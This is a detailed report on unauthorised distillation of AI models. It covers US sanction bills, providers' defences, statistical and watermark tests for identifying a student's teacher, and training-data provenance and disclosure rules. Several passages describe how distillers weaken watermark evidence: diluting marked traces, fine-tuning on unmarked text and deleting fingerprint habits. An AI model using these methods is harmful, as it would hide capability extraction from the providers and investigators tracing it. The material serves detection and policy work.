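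Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens that distillers would have paid for. 许 reports that the company acknowledges doing nothing would be easier, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar measures, because distillers can switch to a less protected model if only some providers invest in defences.

OpenAI closed the offending accounts after the July campaign, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its monitoring and fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning. It also shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and warned that other companies' models had the same flaw. In November it described further work to stop exact traces from leaking.

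Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has argued that technology can solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). Just Security, writing before the October measures, was more pessimistic because operators replaced closed accounts within hours and faced almost no other penalty. Anthropic's results suggest that better defences can greatly reduce the leakage of reasoning, though such defences don't change the incentive to keep trying.

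### US bills and sanctions proposals

The US government has so far issued warnings and threatened sanctions, while Congress has considered several bills.

| Measure | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Describes foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat | Issued on 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Public list of offenders, export restrictions and sanctions | Approved by a House committee on 22 April 2026; not law in mid-November |
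| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks | New House bill, reported on 22 October 2026 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Model Theft Act on 22 April, a week after two representatives introduced it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* and several commentators say that the bill "passed", but they are referring to this committee vote. The bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

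According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities of concern are extracting capabilities from American closed-source models, and the government would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department could then add those entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and the government could impose blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and bar most dealings with Americans. The bill does not target an American university that trains a student model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, since R1 is neither American nor closed.

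The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, are sponsoring it. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. A clear definition could help legitimate researchers whether or not the other bill passes.

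Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would cover models derived by distillation. This could affect the developer of a student model as well as the company that made its teacher, so a group that hopes to supply the US military should check the final text.

An article in Just Security argues that the president can act without waiting for Congress. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List first, since existing rules require only reasonable cause based on specific facts. If the companies continued, the government would cut them off from American cloud computing and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. Full blocking sanctions would come last. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

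Critics of the Model Theft Act object to its reliance on companies' terms of service. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had judged the distillation a breach of their terms, which is a contractual violation. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, argues that this is a poor basis for federal sanctions because terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A provider could therefore widen the reach of federal penalties by editing its own terms. The proposed remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. That test would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes but exclude an honest customer who broke a training ban.

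A second criticism in the same article is that the government could put a company on the public list because of an AI provider's accusation, without independent confirmation. Critics want a public summary of the evidence for each listing. This matters because a provider can accuse a rival without giving technical grounds, as OpenAI did in its statement about Moonshot.

In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado supports a legal response but warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic testing of models. The article's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), also asks for changes to protect legitimate research. Sokhansanj would rather help companies share information about false accounts, with protection from competition law, and thinks sanctions work better as punishment than as prevention.

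Zhipu's case supports that doubt about sanctions. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Yet Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days in June and July 2026. The Entity List restricts exports by American companies but doesn't stop anyone from opening an account under a false name.

Blocking sanctions would be harder to ignore, but they would also affect people uninvolved in the alleged campaigns. Just Security expects the later stages of its plan to place a greater burden on businesses and governments that use Chinese AI. Mathematics groups could also be affected, because many use DeepSeek's models as teachers. A group that depends on such a model should keep a copy of the exact weights and licence it used. If the United States sanctions the model's developer, the group should take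 legal advice before continuing to use it.

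## Testing whether a student was trained on a given teacher

Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind most accusations of unauthorised distillation, but they can often examine the accused company's model. An investigator can test the accusation statistically, starting from the null hypothesis that the student never trained on the teacher's outputs. The p-value is the probability of finding similarity at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis is true. A test's hit rate is the share of distilled students it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of other models it flags.

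Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether any model on the list taught the student. A method that only ranks candidates always ranks one first, even when the true teacher isn't on the list.

### Models that name another developer

Some models name the wrong company when a user asks who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports this for 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different companies in response to different prompts. In the tests in *STEMMA* (2026), the usual wrong answers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

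These are among the companies that web pages about AI mention most, so a model can learn their names without training on their outputs. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related confusion, in which a model gives out another company's links or documentation because its general training data mentioned popular services. The counts can't be used to calculate a hit rate or false alarm rate, because they don't show which models trained on the named company's outputs. Training on algebra solutions is also unlikely to make a student name its teacher, and a developer can easily delete any sentence that names the teacher. A model that gives the wrong company's name is worth investigating, but the name is weak evidence of distillation.

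### Wording and sentence structure

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's writing. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, on summaries, answers or general responses from one of five larger models. A classifier that used only scores for similarity of wording did about as well as chance. A student's own teacher also didn't reliably assign the student's text a higher probability than the other teachers did.

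Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers reduced each text to its parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, verb, adverb", and trained a classifier on the 50 most common sequences of four. Its accuracy was 51% to 71%, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier makes too many errors to support an accusation, and the method assumes that the true teacher is one of the five candidates. The experiments also didn't include mathematics.

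### Comparing the student with an earlier version

Some text is predictable to almost any model, so a student may give a high probability to solutions from a teacher it never had. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier version of the student as a reference. For a solution *y* from candidate teacher *k*, the score is

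$$f_k = \ell_{\text{reference}}(y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Here ℓ is the average cross-entropy loss per token. A high score means the teacher's text became more predictable between the two versions. The investigator needs token probabilities from both versions and a set of solutions from each candidate, but not the original training problems.

The researchers trained 19 students on mathematics solutions from three teachers and tested each student against four candidate teachers. Their method identified the right teacher every time, while using the student's probabilities alone failed for every student of two of the teachers. In a further trial, 32 training examples were enough to rank the right teacher first. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's students and of s1.1-32B, from the s1 project.

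Some of the p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but they concern only whether the true teacher ranked first more often than it would in a random ordering. They don't give the chance that an undistilled model would look this similar. To decide whether any candidate was the teacher, Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two sets of problems. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see how often the method would wrongly identify another candidate.

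| Students tested | Correct detections | False accusations with the true teacher removed |
|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| New teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek's students and s1.1-32B | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

A teacher was "familiar" if the researchers had used its other students to set the margin. Even zero false accusations in 19 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. All six misses among the 19 students involved Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. When the researchers gave the method R1's final answers without the traces, it identified R1 for none of the seven students. The method is therefore poor at identifying proprietary teachers whose reasoning is hidden. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work, but the code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

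*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) applies a similar comparison to individual steps, using the probability of each under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. This helps show what a student took from a known teacher, but doesn't identify an unknown one.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each position, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often. A student trained on this text can pick up the same bias. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens in the student's output. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a conservative p-value for the count:

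$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of positions tested, *g* is the share of green tokens, and γ is the share expected by chance. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green when the expected share is 50%, *p* is about 0.0003. With the same share in 1,000 tokens, *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence.

The random key gives this test a clear null hypothesis, because the output of a student that wasn't trained on the teacher is unrelated to the key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes an exception, WaterMax, which would produce a false positive for an untrained student if its language resembled the teacher's. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a test of another watermark flagged students of an unwatermarked teacher slightly more often than its target false-positive rate of 1%, so investigators should include such students among their controls.

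Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a watermark in a model's outputs can reveal that another model was trained on them, and that without one, detection is difficult in the most realistic settings. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that their test could reach a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

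*TextSeal* (2026) later tested three watermarks by training a 3B student on mathematical traces from a 14B teacher. All three carried over to the student, and the smallest p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The test requires the student's weights and the exact traces it trained on. A provider might be able to find those traces in its records, but only if it knows which accounts collected them.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only text from the student. They feed the text to a small model that never trained on watermarked text, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the text more likely. After subtracting the changes that ordinary mathematical text produces, they compare what remains with the changes produced by the teacher's text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the closest match, the p-value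 is 1 in 1,000.

The new test was tried on 1,200 students, built from 24 starting models and trained on mathematical traces. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when the watermark depended on three. An older test that counts tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

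A distiller can still weaken the evidence. With the three-token watermark, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning traces cut the hit rate for the one-token watermark to 1% at a 1% false alarm rate, although later reinforcement learning lowered it only slightly. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already found that students lose a learned watermark when they train on normal text. It also warns that someone can imitate a watermark to damage its owner's reputation, so a marked text doesn't prove that the owner's model wrote it.

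In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID, a Google DeepMind method, to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models released in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 will do this from launch. Chang and colleagues detected 78% to 100% of students trained on SynthID-marked text at a 0.1% false alarm rate, depending on the number of preceding tokens. This watermark can't confirm Anthropic's September accusations, because the exchanges in question took place between March and July.

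### Fingerprints meant for students

A provider can also choose a watermark that students are likely to learn. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in for the student to find the green tokens that would affect its training most, then make the teacher favour those tokens. They trained 100 students on marked GSM8K traces and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, where the student differed from the stand-in and only its text was available, the test detected 55% of the students trained on marked traces and flagged none of the others. The detection rate for an ordinary green-token watermark was 24%. Because the test included only 100 students trained on unmarked traces, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

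The fingerprint also reduces the teacher's accuracy, which was 67% at this strength and about 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to use such fingerprints only on traffic they already suspect.

Another kind of fingerprint is a visible habit. In *Asking Back* (2026), a teacher ended its replies with a question. Its student did so in 99.6% of replies, compared with 5.1% for a control student. This was a single run with a teacher and student from the same family. A distiller who noticed the questions could delete them, and many mathematics pipelines would remove them anyway because they keep only the solution.

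A judge model can pass a fingerprint to a student through its scores. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge add or subtract a few points when a student's solution showed a chosen habit, such as using coordinates in a geometry problem. The students wrote all their own training text but still learned the habits. The test detected all eight marked students and flagged none of the 40 controls. This would help a provider whose model had served only as a judge.

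### Why mathematics is hard ground

All these methods depend on choices that a writer could have made differently, and a writer has fewer such choices in mathematics. Correct solutions to a routine problem go through similar steps, and standard notation removes much of the remaining variety. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the watermark has no effect because only one continuation is right.

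The green-token test needs much more text when the student rarely has a real choice of token. Suppose a student favours green tokens by 4 percentage points wherever it has such a choice. If it had one at every position, the formula gives a p-value of 0.001 after about 2,200 tokens, or 11 solutions of 200 tokens each. If it has one at only a quarter of positions, the average bias falls to 1 point and the test needs about 34,500 tokens, or 173 solutions. The real numbers are higher, because the test can count each combination of preceding tokens only once, and mathematical text repeats stock phrases.

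Chang and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they trained students on competition-style problems and tested them on several kinds of question. For the one-token watermark and a 1% false alarm rate, they detected 100% of students with problems from the same collection as the training problems, 74% with MATH problems and 14% with GSM8K problems. The short, routine solutions to GSM8K problems may explain part of the drop, but the test also did badly on code and chat, so distance from the training data matters too.

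Long reasoning traces make it easier to test whether a student was trained on a given teacher, because they supply more text and the problem does not determine the wording of their false starts and asides. An investigator should therefore test a suspected student on hard problems that resemble its likely training set, and collect its full reasoning if the service shows it.

### Innocent explanations for a real similarity

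A test can correctly find a teacher's influence without showing that the developer did anything wrong. A base model may learn from AI-written web pages before any deliberate distillation, which is how DeepSeek explained possible traces of OpenAI's models in R1. As more providers watermark their text, future base models may also pick up some of those watermarks from web pages.

A shared dataset can have the same effect. Any student trained on OpenThoughts3 may resemble QwQ-32B, and one trained on the original s1K could show signs of Gemini, even if the student's developer never used either model.

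Models that share a base model have similarities that don't come from training on each other's outputs. Comparing a student with an earlier version of itself removes many of these similarities, but only if that version is a suitable reference. When Rawat and colleagues used a base model instead of an earlier instruct model as the reference for an instruct student of gpt-oss-120B, they never identified the right teacher.

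Indirect distillation is the hardest case to test. In the same researchers' exploratory tests, QwQ-32B looked most like a student of DeepSeek-R1, and R1 showed signs of both OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ. OpenAI's gpt-oss looked most like R1 and that earlier QwQ. The researchers warn against firm conclusions, especially for gpt-oss, because the only earlier OpenAI model they could use as a reference was the much older GPT-2 XL. If these models learned from one another, or from the same source, a new student of any of them could resemble the rest. It is also unclear which teacher the method would identify if one model wrote the traces and another reworded them.

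### How far a positive result should move a judge

The p-value alone doesn't give the probability that a student was distilled. That also depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of similar models that really were distilled from the teacher. If *h* is the hit rate and *a* is the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)a}$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models were distilled from the teacher, an assumed base rate of 5%. Given Chang and colleagues' results for the one-token watermark, the test would flag about 40 of the 50 distilled models and one of the other 950. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of distillation from 5% to 98%. The table applies the same base rate to other tests.

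| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, one-token watermark | 79% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token watermark | 45% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Older token-counting test, three-token watermark | 1.3% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Rawat and colleagues, new teacher | 68% | 26% | 12% |

The first three tests have the same false alarm rate, but the third rarely detects distilled students, so a positive result from it is much weaker evidence. The last row's figures are rough because they come from only 19 students.

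A judge may care more about whether the developer collected the teacher's text against the rules than about whether the student trained on it. Suppose that 2% of the 950 other developers had trained on marked text from a public dataset. The best test would flag about 15 of them and raise one ordinary false alarm. The probability that a flagged developer had collected the text itself would then be only 71%.

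Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. If the test does not detect the three-token watermark in a student, the probability that the student was distilled from the teacher falls only from 5% to 2.8%.

### Account records and outside checks

Account records show who requested the solutions, when, and how they paid, but not what happened to the text afterwards. Tests on the student can show that it trained on the text, but not who collected it, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If account records alone justified a 50% probability that the student trained on the text, a positive result from even the weak third test in the table would raise it to 93%, provided that the two are independent. A provider could link the records and the tests more directly by using a separate watermark key for a group of suspicious accounts. Claude's ordinary watermark can't provide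 this link because it contains no information about the user.

Outsiders can check the most when the student, its earlier version and the teacher are all open-weight, because they can then repeat Rawat and colleagues' comparison. If the student is proprietary, they can still collect text from it for Chang and colleagues' test. The test uses about a million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at the prices in the earlier costing example.

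The main obstacle is that the test requires the watermark key, which the provider holds. Anthropic plans to offer a service that checks text for Claude's watermark, but detecting whether Claude wrote a passage is different from measuring a faint bias in another company's model. A provider that wants others to believe its result could give the key to an independent laboratory, which would choose the decoy keys and run the test. The provider should also register the key before anyone tests the student. Otherwise it could try 1,000 keys on a model that was never trained on its output and report the one that gave a p-value of 0.001 by chance.

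## Recording and disclosing where training solutions came from

A provenance record shows where each training solution came from and what later happened to it. Developers can use it to answer licensing questions, find out which student models a faulty teacher affected, or prepare the disclosures that EU and Californian law can require.

### What to record for each solution

| Entry | What to write down | Why it is useful |
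|---|---|---|
| Problem | Source, licence and any identifier | Checking rights and overlap with tests |
| Teacher | Exact name and version, and a checksum (a code that changes if the file does) for downloaded weights | Finding the right licence, and retesting students if the teacher proves faulty |
| Date | When the teacher wrote the solution | Matching it to the terms and model version of that day |
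| Access route | Own machines, the maker's service or another host, and which account | Finding out which contracts applied |
| Terms | Saved copies of the licence and terms in force that day | Showing what the group had agreed to |
| Sampling settings | Prompts, temperature, token limit and reasoning effort | Repeating the run or tracing an odd habit |
| Checks | Each check, its result and any judge model | Removing solutions if a check proves unreliable |
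| Edits | Each change, what made it, and the original text | Separating the teacher's words from a rewriter's |

Most of these entries are the same for thousands of solutions, so a group can store them once per batch and put the batch number on every row. Each row has to keep its batch number when someone copies or merges the dataset.

### Why the record can seldom be rebuilt

The script that requests a solution already has the model's name, the settings and the time, so saving them takes little work, but recovering them later is much harder. A statistical test might show which of two teacher models probably wrote a solution, but it can't recover the date, the account or the terms that applied. Companies also update the models behind their services, sometimes without changing the name.

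*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a language model may help infer missing provenance, but it recovers only part of the history and may invent details or confirm what the investigator already suspects. The paper proposes cryptographic proofs of which data a training run used. Such a proof would link a student model to its recorded data but wouldn't show that the record named the correct teacher.

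### What audits found

Few published models come with records like this. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, declare their training data.

Training datasets are somewhat easier to identify for models that people use. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 models, nearly all with at least one user "like". They could link 26% to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets declared for a model's ancestors. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names they found didn't lead to a dataset.

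They also checked 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences such as MIT and Apache. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Even when a dataset had both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. By contrast, 74% of the software applications that used these models included both the licence text and a copyright notice for their own code.

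Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label without the licence text may leave users without clear permission. This reading is cautious, since a missing file doesn't prove that the publisher meant to withhold permission. Losing a notice still matters for provenance, because the notice may be the only part of a copy that names the original maker.

Standard formats alone don't solve the problem. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 generated for models on Hugging Face. All had the required fields, but fields such as limitations and meaningful descriptions were often weak or missing. According to earlier work cited in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), these gaps arise because the information needed to fill them doesn't exist.

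### Two mathematical examples

The updated s1K dataset is a good example of disclosure. Its makers published the traces and named the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and the Claude and Qwen models that had helped select the questions. Readers can therefore see the possible conflict with Anthropic's terms, which a shorter description would have hidden.

DeepSeek disclosed less about its six distilled student models. It named the teacher model, but there is no working link to the training data, so outsiders can't check any of the solutions.

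*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses a scale that would separate these two cases. The top grade goes to models whose training datasets are named and public, and a lower grade goes to models whose data is listed in detail but unavailable. For a fine-tuned model, only the fine-tuning data counts. The scale doesn't cover teachers, so a student trained on a public dataset could get the top grade even if the dataset doesn't name the teacher.

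### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. Open-weight models are not exempt. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and publish the summary on their website and alongside the model by the day of release. One stated aim is to show whether developers have used publicly available models to train others, particularly through distillation.

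Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the provider, or someone working for it, created in order to train the model on another model's outputs. A provider that used such data must:

- state whether it is text, images or another type
- name the general-purpose models on the market that produced it, and link to their summaries where available
- give information about any other models that produced it, including its own unreleased ones.

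The section excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so a provider could argue that it need not name a judge model that discarded wrong solutions. The disclosure gap is larger for ready-made datasets. A provider that downloads a public set of AI-written solutions reports it in section 2.1, which requires the dataset's name but not the teacher's, so a developer who trained on OpenThoughts3 could leave out its teacher, QwQ-32B. The provider can also omit the dataset's name if the set makes up no more than 3% of its public training data of that type. The form does not require providers to report the access route, the teacher's terms or the sampling settings.

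Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. All five cover general or image models, but three of them show how well developers disclose teachers. These are the scores for the section on synthetic and other data:

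| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik v3 11B | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 8.9% | 0% |

SmolLM3's usefulness score looks harsh, because Hugging Face left out the field for models on the market but gave the information in the next field. Phi-4's document had much less detail throughout, but Microsoft hadn't labelled it as an AI Act summary. Because the model came out before August 2025, a summary isn't due until August 2027.

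### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A group that fine-tunes someone else's model will rarely owe a summary. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it normally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines give an approximation for many large language models:

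$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change *P*, so a group crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold is 6 trillion. At 8,000 tokens per solution, all 3.2 million solutions in OpenMathReasoning total about 26 billion tokens. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the threshold.

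If the group can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. A group that crosses it has to name the model it modified and report only the data it added.

A developer that trains its own base model is more likely to have duties. Under its guidelines, the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, unless the model can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that could do only mathematics might qualify for that exception. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

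### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 covers much smaller developers. It applies to individuals, companies and government agencies that build or substantially modify a generative AI system for public use by Californians, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, they must post documentation about the training data on their website before release, even if the system is free.

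Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification under the California law if it materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. Distillation is meant to make such a change. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models, so a university group that offers a distilled mathematics model to the public should assume that the law covers it.

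The documentation must address 12 topics. A small developer could answer most of them from its provenance records:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- **Contents:** the purpose of the data, its types and the number of data points
- **Rights and privacy:** any protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
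- **History:** any cleaning or processing, and the dates of collection and first use
- **Synthetic data:** whether the developer used any.

California's law covers many fine-tuners but doesn't expressly require them to name the teacher model. A developer could name the teacher as the source of a dataset, but might comply by writing only "AI-generated solutions". OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, one of which is synthetic data. The EU form requires teachers' names but exempts nearly all fine-tuners.

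### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which handles enforcement for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

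AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 but contains no penalties. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that California is compelling it to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. The state replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish. In March, a judge refused to suspend the law, and developers still have to comply. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

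### A filled-in record for an invented student

Suppose that a university group trains Rowan-7B, an invented mathematics student, from Qwen2.5-7B. It uses 30,000 solutions from gpt-oss-120b and 20,000 from Larch-32B, an invented open-weight model. These are the records for two solutions to the same problem:

| Entry | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | No. 4211, written by the group's staff, CC BY 4.0 | Same |
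| Teacher | gpt-oss-120b, checksum saved | Larch-32B, version 1.2, as stated by the host |
| Date | 14 September 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Access route | The group's own machines | A hosting company, university account |
| Terms | Apache 2.0, copy saved | MIT License and host's terms of 1 September, copies saved |
| Sampling settings | Prompt 3, temperature 1.0, limit of 16,000 tokens | Prompt 3, temperature 0.6, limit of 16,000 tokens |
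| Checks | Answer matches; no overlap with tests | Answer matches; no overlap with tests |
| Edits | None | Script removed a repeated paragraph on 5 October; original kept |
| Teacher's own teacher | Unknown; OpenAI has not published the training data | "A strong reasoning model", according to Larch's model card; group asked on 3 October, no reply |

If each solution averages 8,000 tokens and the group trains on the set three times, the student processes 1.2 billion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold for a base model trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the group does not need to provide an EU summary. It does need to post the AB 2013 documentation if it offers Rowan-7B to Californians.

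The group doesn't know whether gpt-oss-120b had a teacher of its own, and it knows that Larch-32B had one but not which model it was. It therefore can't tell whether Larch's developer broke a provider's terms, whether the unnamed model's licence placed conditions on Larch, or whether that model shares a base with Rowan-7B and could have passed on hidden traits. The law may not require Larch's developer to name the model, because the developer was probably also a fine-tuner below the EU threshold, and in California it might have to disclose only that it used synthetic data.

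A statistical test could suggest a likely teacher for Larch, but the group should keep the result separate and leave the entry as "unknown". Using the batch numbers, the group can train a second student on the 30,000 gpt-oss solutions alone, compare it with Larch, and offer it to any customer that won't accept the gap in Larch's history.
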